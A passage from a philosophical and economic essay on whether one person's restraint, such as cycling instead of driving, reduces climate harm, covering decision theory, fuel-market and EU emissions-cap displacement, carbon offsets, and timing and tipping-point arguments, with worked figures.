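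But a person can consistently support a rule for everyone without following it alone. People who vote for higher income taxes aren't hypocrites if they don't send extra money to the treasury. They want everybody to pay, and one person's payment doesn't bring that about. The charge of hypocrisy is stronger if the woman tells her neighbours to cycle now, without any tax, because she is then asking them to do what she won't. So integrity gives her a stronger reason to cut her emissions if she preaches personal restraint than if she only demands new laws, though she could also restore her integrity by preaching less.

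In *When Utilitarians Should Be Virtue Theorists* (2007), Dale Jamieson argues that even people who care only about consequences should develop virtues, settled habits that don't change with other people's conduct, because calculation works badly. If everyone's restraint depends on what others are doing, each person can use the others' failure as an excuse, and nobody holds back.

That is a good argument for habits, but it doesn't show which ones to adopt. Some acts that look virtuous lose their appeal when they achieve nothing. In one of Nefsky's cases, three walkers meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. The walkers have $5, $10 and a quarter. The $5 and $10 buy three bars, and the quarter buys nothing more. Nye and colleagues point out that the first two walkers are kind to put in their money, while the third would show no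 comparable virtue by adding the quarter. If the third walker had $1 instead of a quarter, adding it would buy the hikers a fourth bar.

If kindness depends on what the money does, the woman can't appeal to kindness without asking what her cycling does. Different virtues also support different answers about how much she should give up. A temperate person might sell the car, while Budolfson's virtuous commuter keeps driving for her family's sake.

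### Her choice as evidence

People who think alike tend to choose alike. Suppose each robber in the prisoner's dilemma believes there is a probability p that the other will make the same choice she does. If she stays silent, she can expect p + 10(1 − p) years in prison. If she confesses, she can expect 8p years, since a lone confessor goes free. Silence gives her the shorter expected sentence when p is above 10/17, or about 59%. Under evidential decision theory, she should stay silent in that case, but under causal decision theory she should confess whatever p is, because her choice can't change what the other robber does.

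Asker and Stefánsson apply the same contrast to the Sunday drive. On the evidential theory, the driver compares the chance of some very harmful concentration of greenhouse gas given that she drives with its chance given that she doesn't. The chance may be considerably higher given that she drives, because her driving is a sign that many others will drive. On the causal theory, she holds fixed what other drivers do, so the two chances are almost the same.

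How much this changes her decision depends on whose interests she counts. Suppose the drive does $3.70 of harm, as before, and she expects 100 more people to go for an identical drive if she goes than if she stays at home. The evidential theory counts both the harm those drivers do and the enjoyment they get. If each of them enjoys the drive as much as she does, and she counts everyone equally, the harm and the enjoyment are both multiplied by 101 and the verdict doesn't change. If she gives strangers a tenth of the weight she gives herself, the extra drivers matter a great deal.

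| Weight she gives to strangers | Causal theory: stay at home if the drive is worth less than | Evidential theory: stay at home if the drive is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| The same as herself | $3.70 | $3.70 |
| One tenth | $0.37 | $3.40 |

The second row comes from comparing her own pleasure plus a tenth of the other 100 people's with a tenth of the harm from all 101 drives. With more people like her, the break-even value rises towards $3.70 but never passes it. So a rather selfish person who follows the evidential theory can end up behaving almost as if she were impartial. The theory requires nothing more of someone who is already impartial, unless she ignores the pleasure the other drivers would lose.

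Critics of evidential decision theory say that a person should choose acts that cause good outcomes, not acts that are merely evidence of them. Suppose smoking were harmless, but a gene caused both cancer and a taste for cigarettes. Giving up smoking would then be good news about a person's genes but would not change them, and it seems foolish to give up a pleasure for that. Likewise, staying at home may be evidence that others will do the same, but it does not cause them to. Defenders such as Arif Ahmed reply that people who choose acts correlated with better outcomes do better in the long run. Asker and Stefánsson mention a third view, that there may be no fact about which theory is correct.

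In the woman's case, the figure of 100 is more doubtful than the theory. Once she has noticed how tempted she is to drive, her final decision may tell her very little more about anyone else. The figure also leaves out anyone who stays at home because she does. Those people count under both theories because she influences them, and there is better evidence on whether people copy one another than there is for the figure of 100.

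### Asking what everyone should do

Suppose two people must each choose A or B without talking. They get $10 each if both choose A, $5 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Almost anyone would choose A. But under standard game theory, each person should choose whatever she expects the other to choose, which doesn't rule out B. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden explain the choice of A by team reasoning. Each player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?", finds the best combination of choices and does her part in it. If the two robbers in the prisoner's dilemma reason this way, they both stay silent.

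Climate campaigners often reason from a shared obligation to an individual one. Björnsson, in *On individual and shared obligations*, describes an activist who believes that together we can largely solve the problem, that we therefore ought to, and that each of us ought to help, at least if success is likely enough. Björnsson argues that all the affluent people alive can share an obligation because each of them is an agent, even though they don't form an organised agent with a will of its own. He aims to show that the activist's outlook is coherent and doesn't claim to prove it correct. Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, also bases a personal duty to cut emissions on collective responsibility, using Elizabeth Cripps's account of it.

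In *How We Cooperate* (2019), the economist John Roemer proposes that people in the same position each ask which action they would want everyone to take. He calls this calculation Kantian optimisation, after Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow.

Suppose ten villagers drive to town. A first trip each week is worth $16 to each villager, a second $12, a third $8 and a fourth $4, and further trips are worth nothing. The fumes from each trip do $1 of harm to every villager, including the driver. A villager who considers only herself makes four trips, because each is worth more to her than the $1 of harm it does her. The table shows what happens if everyone makes the same number of trips.

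| Trips by each villager | Value of her trips to her | Harm to her from everyone's fumes | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16 | $10 | $6 |
| 2 | $28 | $20 | $8 |
| 3 | $36 | $30 | $6 |
| 4 | $40 | $40 | $0 |

Each villager would want everyone to make two trips, so a Kantian makes two. She can reach this answer without caring about her neighbours, but she needs them to make two trips as well. If she alone cuts back from four trips to two, she gives up trips worth $12 and avoids $2 of harm from fumes, so she loses $10. The other nine gain $2 each, so the village gains $8 overall, but a self-interested villager would never agree to this. Sugden and Roemer accept that this kind of reasoning depends on trust that others will join in, and Bacharach allows for the chance that some won't. Without that trust, acting on Roemer's question can be a mistake. In a town where hardly anyone is working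 on the levee, a resident who did so would go out to dig although the levee is certain to be too low.

It is also unclear what counts as doing the same. The woman might want everyone to give up a car, or cut a tonne, or cut a tenth of their emissions. Someone in Kiribati who emits 0.62 tonnes a year can't cut a whole tonne. For people in different positions, Roemer's test is for each person to ask whether she would like everybody to change what they do by the same proportion. The answers differ with income and with how much each person suffers from warming, so the woman can't get a price for herself directly from the test.

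In the simplest case, where everyone faces the same costs and harms, the Kantian method gives a price. If everyone cuts a tonne, each person avoids $185 of harm, so any cut that costs less than that is worth making. This assumes that the harm from a tonne stays the same as people cut back. If it fell steadily from $185 to $100 as everyone cut back, the average would be $142.50, and a Kantian would refuse a cut that costs $160. An impartial person who expects others to carry on emitting would make it, because her tonne would still do $185 of harm. Displacement can reverse this. If others undo 40% of her cut, it prevents only $111 of harm, so the impartial person refuses a $130 cut. The Kantian still makes it, because she imagines everyone cutting and nobody undoing her cut.

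## Whether one person's restraint lowers total emissions

The 40% used so far for the share of the woman's cut that other people undo is an invented figure. The true share depends on what she gives up and where she lives. For diesel it depends mainly on the oil market, for a flight it depends on how the airline plans its schedule, and for electricity in much of Europe it depends on the rules of an emissions cap.

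### The fuel she leaves behind

When one driver stops buying diesel, sellers have a little more than they can sell at the current price, so the price falls very slightly. Other drivers then buy a little more, and oil producers pump a little less. World consumption falls only by the amount that producers cut back.

Economists measure these responses with elasticities. Let s be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which producers cut output when the price falls by 1%. Let e be the size of the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1%. If total consumption is Q and the price falls by a small fraction x, producers cut sQx units and other buyers take eQx more. She has bought one unit less, so the market balances again when

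1 − eQx = sQx

This makes Qx equal to 1 / (s + e), and the fall in total consumption, sQx, is therefore

s / (s + e)

Other buyers take the remaining e / (s + e), the displaced share d. If both elasticities are 0.5, half of her cut survives. If supply has an elasticity of 1.0 and demand 0.3, 77% survives.

At $185 a tonne, her cut prevents $92.50 of harm if half of it survives and about $142 if 77% does. Cycling costs her $100, so if she counts everyone equally, she should keep the car in the first case and cycle in the second. Cycling is worthwhile only if supply is at least nearly 1.2 times as responsive as demand.

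How demand for fuel responds to price is fairly well known. The transport economists Phil Goodwin, Joyce Dargay and Mark Hanly reviewed the evidence in 2004 and found that a lasting 10% rise in the price of fuel cuts consumption by about 2.5% within a year and by over 6% in the long run. If e is 0.6, she needs a supply elasticity of about 0.7. But drivers respond to the price at the pump, which also covers refining and tax. If a 10% fall in the price of crude oil lowers the pump price by only 5%, the elasticity of demand with respect to the crude price is 0.3, and she needs a supply elasticity of only about 0.35.

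The supply response is harder to estimate. Oil companies keep pumping from a finished well as long as the price covers its running costs, so output hardly falls at first when the price drops. Over a decade, a lower price deters them from drilling some new wells. The effect also depends on the big exporters: one person's restraint lowers total emissions more if they cut output to hold up the price, and less if they pump more to protect their income.

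Economists have estimated the whole ratio for chicken. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, cite a figure of 0.76 from Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, so if Americans ate a million more chickens, farmers would raise about 760,000 more. McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, think the long-run ratio is close to one. Competition keeps chicken farmers' profits thin, so when the price drops, the weakest farmers leave the business until the price again covers the costs of those who remain. This reasoning holds if the remaining farmers have similar costs to those who left. Oil fields vary widely in cost, and a lower price shuts out the expensive ones while the cheap ones keep producing. So neither chicken figure applies to diesel, and beef and flights have their own ratios.

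She will also spend the money she saves on something else. The philosopher Ted Warfield argues that in a complex economy even paying a phone bill supports factory farms, because the phone company's staff buy chicken. McMullen and Halteman calculate that $100 spent on a phone bill adds about 1.6 cents to spending on meat and eggs, a trivial amount compared with $100 spent on chicken. The effect is larger for carbon, since nearly everything people buy causes some emissions. The world emits about a third of a kilogram of fossil CO2 for every dollar of output. If she saves $400 a year on diesel and spends it on average goods, those goods cause about 130 kilograms of emissions, offsetting part of the tonne she avoids.

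### Orders that come in crates

One driver staying at home won't visibly move the price of oil, and farmers don't raise animals one at a time. Shelly Kagan answers that rare large effects make up for the many purchases that change nothing. If a butcher reorders chickens in crates of 25, only one customer in every 25 triggers an order. A customer who doesn't know the count therefore has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, an average of one bird per customer.

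McMullen and Halteman estimate the chance that one shopper's choice affects chicken production. A large American grower raises about 329,000 chickens a year. If the smallest change a distributor can make is to delay a delivery of chicks by one day, that change amounts to about 900 birds, and a shopper has roughly a 1-in-900 chance of causing it.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, replies that a buyer's chance of triggering a larger order can be far smaller than 1 in the number of extra items ordered. In the paper's example, Richard sells paper T-shirts, which are so cheap to make that he doesn't mind waste. He prints 20,000 at the start of each month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows this has almost no chance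 of taking sales past 18,000. Her purchase might trigger 5,000 extra shirts, but her chance of doing so is far below 1 in 5,000, so the expected effect is practically zero.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains have enough slack to put most shoppers in the same position. Supermarkets sell out-of-date meat to dog food makers. Many ranchers raise as many cattle as their budget allows and feed the herd less when times are hard. Those who lease public land tend to stock it to the limit their permits allow. He says that switching off the lights at home changes the neighbourhood's voltage by too little for any power company to measure. He concludes that the expected effect of one purchase is closer to zero than to the average effect.

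Much of this dispute is about what the buyer knows. Richard's customer knows both his usual sales and the number that would make him print more. Hedden accepts in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that someone who knows this much can usually rule out having an effect. But a shopper who knows only that buffers exist has little idea where the thresholds are. Buffers spread the thresholds further apart, so a purchase is less likely to cross one but generally has a larger effect if it does. Hedden also doubts that ranchers' plans are as fixed as Budolfson suggests, because a year of low profits leaves them with less to invest the next year and may lead some to switch to sheep.

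Waste doesn't necessarily make a shop's orders less responsive to sales. Isaacs and colleagues compare a shop that orders exactly the number of chickens it expects to sell with one that always orders a thousand more. The second shop throws away far more meat, but an extra sale raises the next order by the same amount at both shops.

A long chain of middlemen weakens the effect of a group's restraint as well as one person's. Isaacs and colleagues imagine shops that send their orders to the wholesaler by carrier pigeon, with a 10% chance of arrival, and wholesalers who pass them on by skywriting, which also works 10% of the time. Each signal then has a 1% chance of reaching the farm, however many people are buying. So if such buffers made one person's restraint pointless, they would make a million people's restraint nearly pointless too. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) likewise argues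 that most arguments of this kind count against the group's effort as much as the individual's. Yet American chicken production has risen along with consumption, so the signals seem to get through.

Budolfson could still argue that production might respond to a million shoppers but not to the next one, if consumption is currently far from a threshold. Isaacs and colleagues reply that nobody knows total consumption precisely enough to tell. They suppose that a buyer estimates American consumption in 2022 at 9.6 billion chickens and is 95% sure that this is right to within 20 million. Even if production changes in sudden jumps, she doesn't know how close consumption is to the next one. They calculate that her purchase still adds at least 0.68 of a chicken to production on average.

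For the ethics of eating chicken, a much smaller figure would do. Isaacs and colleagues say that 0.25 would not change their verdict, and Hedden thinks even 0.01 might be enough, because the bird suffers so much more than the diner gains. But at $185 a tonne, the woman with the car needs at least 54% of her cut to remain as a reduction in total emissions, so an argument that her effect is "not negligible" is not enough.

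Budolfson's objection doesn't fit diesel well. Richard's paper shirts fall apart after a month, so an unsold one has no effect on the next month's stock, but diesel can be stored. If she leaves 50 litres in a filling station's tank, the station needs its next delivery slightly later, and the delay passes back up the supply chain. McMullen and Halteman make the same point about unsold chickens, which count towards the grocer's next order, whereas a vote in a decided election can't be saved for another one. The objection doesn't fit electricity well either. Grids store little energy, so automatic controls keep adjusting the output of power stations to match what people use. An effect can be real even if it is too small for a meter to register. She can reasonably use the market ratio for fuel without reducing it much further to account for buffers.

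### Planes that fly anyway

Airline seats are more like Richard's shirts, since an empty seat is worthless once the plane has left. On a normal route, though, the airline adjusts its schedule to its bookings. Suppose a flight emits 100 tonnes and the airline plans for 150 passengers per flight. If it drops a flight for every 150 passengers it loses, each passenger who stays at home has a 1-in-150 chance of preventing 100 tonnes, or about 0.67 tonnes on average. The price effect reduces this saving, because airlines discount seats to avoid leaving them empty, and some of the people who buy those seats would otherwise not have flown.

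During the pandemic, airlines flew nearly empty planes to keep their airport slots, regardless of bookings. At Europe's busiest airports, an airline normally has to use a slot at least 80% of the time to keep it for the next season. While that rule determined whether a plane took off, a person who stayed at home saved only the small amount of fuel needed to carry one more passenger. A thousand people staying at home would have saved hardly more, so the case doesn't show that individuals are powerless where groups are not. Regulators had to loosen the rule before the planes could stay on the ground.

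If the woman thinks there is a 5% chance that the airline would fly her plane just to keep its slot, her expected saving falls from 0.67 tonnes to 0.63. Producers can also react quickly when demand collapses. When restaurants closed during the pandemic, one American chicken processor destroyed 750,000 unhatched eggs a week, according to a *New York Times* report that Isaacs and colleagues quote.

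### Under an emissions cap

Under a cap on emissions, the supply of allowances doesn't respond to price at all, so s is zero and the formula gives zero. Somebody else uses the allowance she frees, which is called the waterbed effect. In the European Union's Emissions Trading System, power stations, factories and airlines on flights within Europe must hand in one allowance for every tonne they emit. Her diesel is outside this system, although the EU plans a separate cap for road fuel.

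If one person saves electricity, total emissions may fall even under the EU's cap. The EU withdraws allowances from the market when too many are in circulation and puts them in the Market Stability Reserve. Since 2023 it has cancelled any allowances in the reserve above 400 million. An allowance left unused because she saved electricity may therefore end up in the reserve and be cancelled. Flörchinger, Perino and colleagues (2025), in *Let Your Choice Be Your Voice*, give an expert estimate that under the rules of summer 2022, cutting 10 tonnes at a German coal plant lowered EU emissions by about 4.2 tonnes. That matches two years of withdrawals at the rate then in force, 24% of the surplus per year, since 1 − 0.76² is 0.42.

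The rules have since changed, and her effect now depends on how many allowances are in circulation and in the reserve. When between 833 million and 1,096 million are in circulation, the reserve takes in everything above 833 million. Sandbag (2026), a climate think tank, put the number in circulation at 892 million at the end of 2025. At that level, almost every extra unused allowance goes into the reserve. On 1 January 2026 the EU cancelled 270 million allowances in the reserve, leaving exactly 400 million, the limit above which allowances are cancelled. Any allowance added after that is due for cancellation, so a tonne saved lowers total emissions by nearly a tonne.

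In October 2026, EU negotiators agreed to raise the limit to 700 million allowances as soon as the EU formally adopts the change (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*, 2026). The European Parliament backed the agreement in November by 403 votes to 78 (Votemap, *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*). Once the change takes effect, the reserve will have room for another 300 million allowances, so the ones she frees would stay there uncancelled and could in principle return to the market. Ďurana, Stagnaro and Andersen (2026) argue in *Carbon Theatre* that current market conditions make such a release virtually impossible. If they are right, the higher limit makes little difference to her for now.

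Her effect could still disappear within a year or two. If the number of allowances in circulation drops below 833 million, the reserve takes in none, and those she frees stay with companies that can use them. At the end of 2025 the number was only 59 million above that threshold. A European Commission proposal from July 2026 would also change how officials count the allowances in circulation. ICAP, a partnership of governments that run carbon markets, says this would lower the 2027 figure by about 173 million and bring forward releases from the reserve. The same reduction in the 2025 figure would put it well below the threshold. A person who saves a tonne of emissions from electricity in the EU can therefore expect anything from nearly the full effect to none, depending on when she does it.

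Governments can also change the cap. According to Dwyer's *Q&A* (2026), the Commission's July proposal would make emissions under the cap fall more slowly from 2031. Lower demand makes a tight cap cheaper to meet, so restraint today could make it slightly easier for politicians to keep one. One person's restraint could therefore have some effect even under a firm cap, but nobody has a good way to estimate it.

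### Having a child

Policy makes the most difference to the estimated effect of having a child. In 2009 Paul Murtaugh and Michael Schlax proposed assigning each parent half of a child's emissions, a quarter of each grandchild's, and so on down the generations. In 2017 Seth Wynes and Kimberly Nicholas drew on their method to estimate that having one fewer child saves 58.6 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, many times the saving from living without a car.

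These numbers are so large because they are based on the assumption that people will keep emitting at today's rates. At the American average of 14.5 tonnes a year, a child who lives for 80 years emits 1,160 tonnes, and each parent is assigned half, or 580. If the child has two children, the parent is assigned a quarter of each grandchild's emissions, which adds another 580, and every later generation of two-child families adds the same amount. After four generations, the parent's share is 2,320 tonnes. If emissions per person instead fall steadily to zero over the 30 years after the birth, the child emits about 218 tonnes and the parent's share is 109. Grandchildren born after emissions reach zero add nothing, so the parent's total is about one twenty-first of the 2,320 tonnes.

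Johannes Ackva and John Halstead of Founders Pledge object to the high estimates on these grounds. They point out that emissions per person are falling in most rich countries, and that the EU, Britain, Switzerland, California and a group of north-eastern US states have emissions limits that are more or less binding. In Britain, where the legal target covers the whole economy, they doubt that more children could raise domestic emissions at all, though they would make the target slightly harder to meet. Even in American states with weaker policies, they think the estimate that allows for policy is much closer to the truth.

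The weak point is the assumption that governments will keep their promises. Ackva and Halstead say that doubting this assumption changes their conclusions only marginally. But in the example above, a one-in-four chance that emissions per person never fall more than doubles the parent's share for the child alone, from 109 tonnes to about 227. That is still far below 2,320, so their criticism of the old figures holds. However, someone who expects the targets to fail should not use Ackva and Halstead's figures either.

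### Paying someone else to cut

The woman could also keep driving and buy an offset. Broome puts the price of reliable offsets at about $10 a tonne, a tenth of what cycling costs her. One of the projects he describes supplies efficient stoves to people in African countries who cook with wood.

A seller of carbon credits for efficient stoves has to estimate how much wood each household would have burned without the new stove, which nobody can observe. The household might have bought a better stove anyway, or might keep using the old one as well. A credit is "additional" only if the reduction would not have happened without the payment. A higher estimate of the wood saved gives the seller more credits to sell, and buyers who want cheap credits have little reason to object. Offsets for protecting forests also risk displacement, in which loggers move to another forest.

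In 2024 Benedict Probst and colleagues reviewed studies covering almost a billion tonnes of carbon credits and estimated in *Nature Communications* that less than 16% of the credits represented real emission reductions. The share was 11% for cookstove projects, 25% for avoided deforestation and 68% for projects that destroy HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product. Wind farms in China showed no significant reduction, presumably because developers would have built them anyway.

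| Way of preventing a tonne | Price per nominal tonne | Share that is real | Price per real tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average credit in the review | $10 | 16% | $62.50 |
| Stove credit | $10 | 11% | $91 |
| Cycling, supply elasticity 1.0 and demand 0.3 | $100 | 77% | $130 |
| Cycling, both elasticities 0.5 | $100 | 50% | $200 |

Even after this correction, the offsets in the table are cheaper than cycling. That assumes she gets an average credit at Broome's price, but a particular credit may not reduce emissions at all. At $10, offsets remain cheaper than fully effective cycling unless fewer than one credit in ten is real. If half of her own cut is displaced, they remain cheaper unless fewer than one in twenty is real.

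She could instead buy an EU allowance and never use it. No one has to guess what a household would have done, because the cap fixes the number of allowances. Flörchinger and colleagues count ten cancelled allowances as a full ten tonnes. The charity that bought theirs followed a procedure known as "buy, bank, burn", which means holding allowances for some years before cancelling them. The delay matters because the size of the surplus determines how many allowances the reserve withdraws. If she cancels an allowance immediately, it leaves the surplus, so the reserve may withdraw one fewer and undo her purchase. While she holds it, it still counts as surplus, and the reserve keeps withdrawing others because of it.

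## Whether one tonne adds harm or only shifts its timing

Even if neither the fuel market nor an emissions cap undoes the woman's cut, and the world emits one tonne less, some philosophers think this would help nobody, because everyone else's emissions would bring the air to the same state a fraction of a second later. Whether they are right depends on how a tonne of CO2 affects the temperature and how long the effect lasts.

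### What a tonne does to the temperature

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that every trillion tonnes of CO2 warms the planet by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. One tonne therefore adds about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³°C. Global emissions of about 43 billion tonnes a year add nearly 0.02°C annually, and no instrument could detect one person's share of that warming.

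Warming rises almost in a straight line with total emissions because several effects roughly offset one another. The more CO2 the air already holds, the less extra heat each new tonne traps, but the oceans and forests also absorb a smaller share of each new tonne, so more of it stays in the air. If people stopped emitting CO2, the temperature would stay roughly level for centuries rather than fall. Bakshi notes that those who deny individual harm might reply that the deep oceans eventually take up most of the carbon. The 0.45°C figure already allows for this, because it relates warming to the CO2 people emit, not the CO2 that stays in the air.

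Harm is less regular than warming, as Cullity notes. In DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, damage depends on the warming and on its square. If only the square mattered, E tonnes would do kE² of harm for some constant k, and the next tonne would do about 2kE, twice the average of kE. Hiller's shortcut, which gives each drive an average share of the harm, would then underestimate the harm by about half. Broome treats harm as roughly proportional to cumulative emissions, in which case the next tonne does about the same harm as the average one.

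### A fraction of a second

Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong don't deny that CO2 warms the planet, but they argue, in a passage that Asker and Stefánsson quote, that if someone gives up a Sunday drive, the air still reaches the same concentration "only a fraction of a second later". They see no moral importance in whether the effects come now or a second later. Budolfson makes the same argument about tipping points. Even if one person's emissions this week pushed the climate over one, "an entire planet of other people" would have pushed it over at practically the same time.

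Vance (2025), in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, finds this persuasive and compares the CO2 added to the air by burning a gallon of fuel to one drop from an eye-dropper added to a flood a metre deep over an area 40 times the size of Vatican City. The proportions are about the same, but the comparison leaves out time. A flood drains away in days or weeks, while much of the extra CO2 is still in the air a century later.

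One tonne does shift the timing by only a fraction of a second. At 43.3 billion tonnes a year, the world emits a tonne about every 0.73 milliseconds. If someone cuts one tonne and everyone else carries on as before, cumulative emissions reach each later level 0.73 milliseconds late. Giving up a 50-mile drive delays them by about 0.015 milliseconds. Even an American who emits 14.5 tonnes a year for 80 years makes cumulative emissions reach each later level less than a second early.

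Asker and Stefánsson answer with a graph of two lines, showing the concentration of CO2 over the next century with and without the drive. The lines almost overlap, but the one with the drive stays higher for as long as the gas lasts, which they put at 300 to 1,000 years, and the whole area between the lines matters. A higher concentration goes with more storms, floods and droughts. Someone can agree that it doesn't matter whether a given storm strikes now or a second later and still care that storms are slightly more likely at every moment for centuries.

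A little arithmetic shows how much a delay can be worth. Imagine the next century's climate damage as a film whose worst scenes come last. Her cut starts the film 0.73 milliseconds late, but the century ends on time, so the world sees 0.73 milliseconds more of the mild opening and 0.73 milliseconds less of the ending. What she prevents is the difference between the two. If emissions stay constant, and if harm depends only on how much CO2 people have emitted so far, this comes to

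harm prevented per tonne = rise in annual harm / annual emissions

If damage in 2100 is $8 trillion a year higher than now, roughly 7% of today's world output, avoiding her tonne prevents about $185 of damage ($8 trillion divided by 43.3 billion). Discounting would lower that figure, and damage after 2100 would raise it. The calculation assumes that Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong are right about the delay.

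| What the warming brings | What a delay of 0.73 milliseconds prevents |
|---|---|
| Damage that ends up $8 trillion a year higher | $185 |
| Deaths that end up a million a year higher | About 1/43,000 of a death |
| A single loss of $1 trillion that was coming anyway | About 46 cents, at 2% interest |
| The end of human life | 69 days of life in total, spread over everyone |

The timing argument works for a single loss that is certain to happen. If the sea is going to destroy an old lighthouse, it hardly matters whether this happens a millisecond later. But most climate harm continues once it starts. A family whose fields go under water loses a harvest every year from then on, and a hotter climate keeps producing heat waves. So even if avoiding a tonne only means that the same concentration comes a moment later, it doesn't follow that the same harm comes a moment later.

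### Typhoons in different places

Broome has a different reply to the timing argument. The atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that it follows fixed laws but tiny differences in its present state grow until nobody can predict what it will do. In passages that Bakshi quotes, Broome says that if someone goes for a Sunday drive, the world's weather will be entirely different after a few decades. Typhoons will form at other times and places, and different people will be exposed to cholera, so the drive will cause some deaths and prevent others. Broome concludes that there is no chance that the drive does neither harm nor good.

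That may be too strong. Cullity cites atmospheric research suggesting that very small disturbances usually die out before they affect large storms. Nefsky objects that even if Broome is right, chaos is as likely to help as to hurt. Delaying everything by a fraction of a second might steer a storm into a city or away from one, and she thinks these chances cancel out. Broome himself says the drive is about as likely to do good as harm. So even if chaos means that the drive changes something, that gives the woman no reason to stay at home.

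Morgan-Knapp and Goodman think that a drive is slightly more likely to cause harm than to prevent it, because the car's CO2 adds energy to the atmosphere. A walk in the park also disturbs the air and could set off a hurricane, but nobody has any reason to think that it is more likely to cause one than to prevent one. Nefsky replies that the drive can only shift the timing of harm by an instant, and that such a small shift is no more likely to make things worse than better.

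Her reply therefore depends on the timing argument. At any given moment the air holds slightly more CO2 with the drive than without it, and climate scientists have found that more CO2 makes harmful weather more frequent. Philosophy Now's *Collective Action and Climate Change* argues that the possible effects of a diesel car can be spread evenly around an average that is itself harmful. Suppose her tonne, by disturbing the weather, has a 30% chance of causing a deadly typhoon and a 29.99% chance of preventing one. The net effect is an increase of 1 in 10,000 in the chance of a deadly typhoon. The real increase is surely much smaller, and it comes from the warming, not from chaotic effects on the weather.

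### Where emissions stop

Nefsky allows one exception to the timing argument. If global emissions peak and then decline, the peak might fall exactly at a threshold for some further harm. If any one earlier drive had not taken place, other people's emissions would not have crossed the threshold a moment later, so every earlier drive would have made a difference. She calls this coincidence highly unlikely but accepts that it gives each drive a tiny chance of doing harm.

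The peak that matters is the peak in warming, which comes later than the peak in emissions. If annual emissions fell by half next year, CO2 would still build up and the planet would keep warming until net emissions were close to zero. Warming has a peak in any future where it stops, so Nefsky's exception covers many possible futures. The woman's driving adds one tonne to the final total whether she does it in the last year of fossil fuels or decades earlier.

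Crossing some thresholds could have enormous effects. Lawford-Smith describes how melting sea ice exposes open water, which stores more heat and melts more ice from below. The permanently frozen ground of the far north holds roughly 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon, and some of it would escape as the ground thawed. A tipping point is the point at which such a change becomes self-sustaining, and scientists know only roughly where these points are. In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated in *Science* that the Greenland ice sheet's tipping point is at about 1.5°C of warming, with a possible range of 0.8 to 3°C.

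If every additional million tonnes of emissions sets off a flood, actual harm rises in jumps. Expected harm still rises smoothly, because nobody knows where the thresholds are.

The range from 0.8 to 3°C for Greenland's tipping point corresponds to nearly 5 trillion tonnes of CO2. If the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and warming stops within it, a single tonne has about one chance in 5 trillion of deciding whether the ice sheet survives. That is as unlikely as Nefsky says. But if losing the ice sheet did $100 trillion of damage, the expected harm from each tonne would still be about $20 from Greenland alone. If warming is bound to go well past 3°C, an individual can only delay the loss of the ice sheet.

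Asker and Stefánsson add that the word "threshold" may mislead, since a little more CO2 makes a particular flood more likely without guaranteeing it. Lawford-Smith calls limits such as 2°C rules of thumb that politicians chose, and a world at 2.01°C is nearly the same as one at 2°C. So the woman can't conclude that her emissions stop mattering once the world has missed a target.

### Harm from a single project

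Researchers have begun to estimate the damage that one company or project does. Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin, writing in *Nature* in 2025, simulated the recent climate with and without the emissions from Chevron's products. They found that those emissions very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion of losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020. The same year, Nerilie Abram and colleagues estimated in *npj Climate Action* that the Scarborough gas project in Western Australia would emit 876 million tonnes of CO2. They expect these emissions to warm the planet by 0.00039°C, expose about 516,000 more people to unprecedented heat and cause 484 more heat deaths in Europe by 2100.

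According to Mother Jones' *Here's Some Depressing Math* (2021), the 4 million tonnes that an average American coal plant emits in a year will cause 904 deaths by the end of the century, a figure based on Bressler's estimate of deaths per tonne.

These studies make it hard to claim that only humanity as a whole does harm. They are weaker evidence about a single car, because nobody observed the 904 deaths or the 0.00039°C. Scarborough's estimated warming is the warming from one tonne multiplied by 876 million, so the estimate assumes that warming is proportional to emissions and doesn't test it. The Chevron figure measures the losses attributed to the company. If Chevron had left its oil in the ground, losses would have fallen by less than that, because other producers would have sold more of theirs.

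Bakshi makes a similar complaint about the social cost of carbon, which Broome uses to measure the harm of a drive. To estimate the damage from one tonne, PAGE, one of the models behind such estimates, adds a billion tonnes of carbon in one year and divides the extra damage by a billion. Someone who denies that one person's emissions do harm can still accept that a billion tonnes do, so Bakshi thinks Broome assumes what he needs to prove.

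The division does give the average effect of a cut, however. If a billion people each cut one tonne, one after another, the effects must add up to the effect of all billion cuts. Some cuts may do nothing and others a great deal, but on average each has a billionth of the total effect. The woman might still expect hers to do less than the average if she knew that the climate was far from any threshold, but nobody knows that. Bakshi also warns against treating responsibility as a fixed amount to be shared out. That is fair about blame, since two people who plan a murder together can each be fully to blame for it. But the damage is a definite amount, and the effects of successive cuts add up to it.

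### Two millionths of a second each

Broome's lower estimate is that a tonne of CO2 shortens people's lives by 4 hours in total. Spread over 8.2 billion people, that is under two millionths of a second each, which can seem like no loss at all.

Probably nobody loses exactly a few microseconds of life. Asker and Stefánsson distinguish the minute harm each person can expect beforehand from the harm that actually happens, which may be a flood that kills someone. Most of the 4 hours probably comes from small chances that particular people lose years of their lives. Someone who thinks that losing microseconds doesn't matter can still think that a small chance of drowning a person matters.

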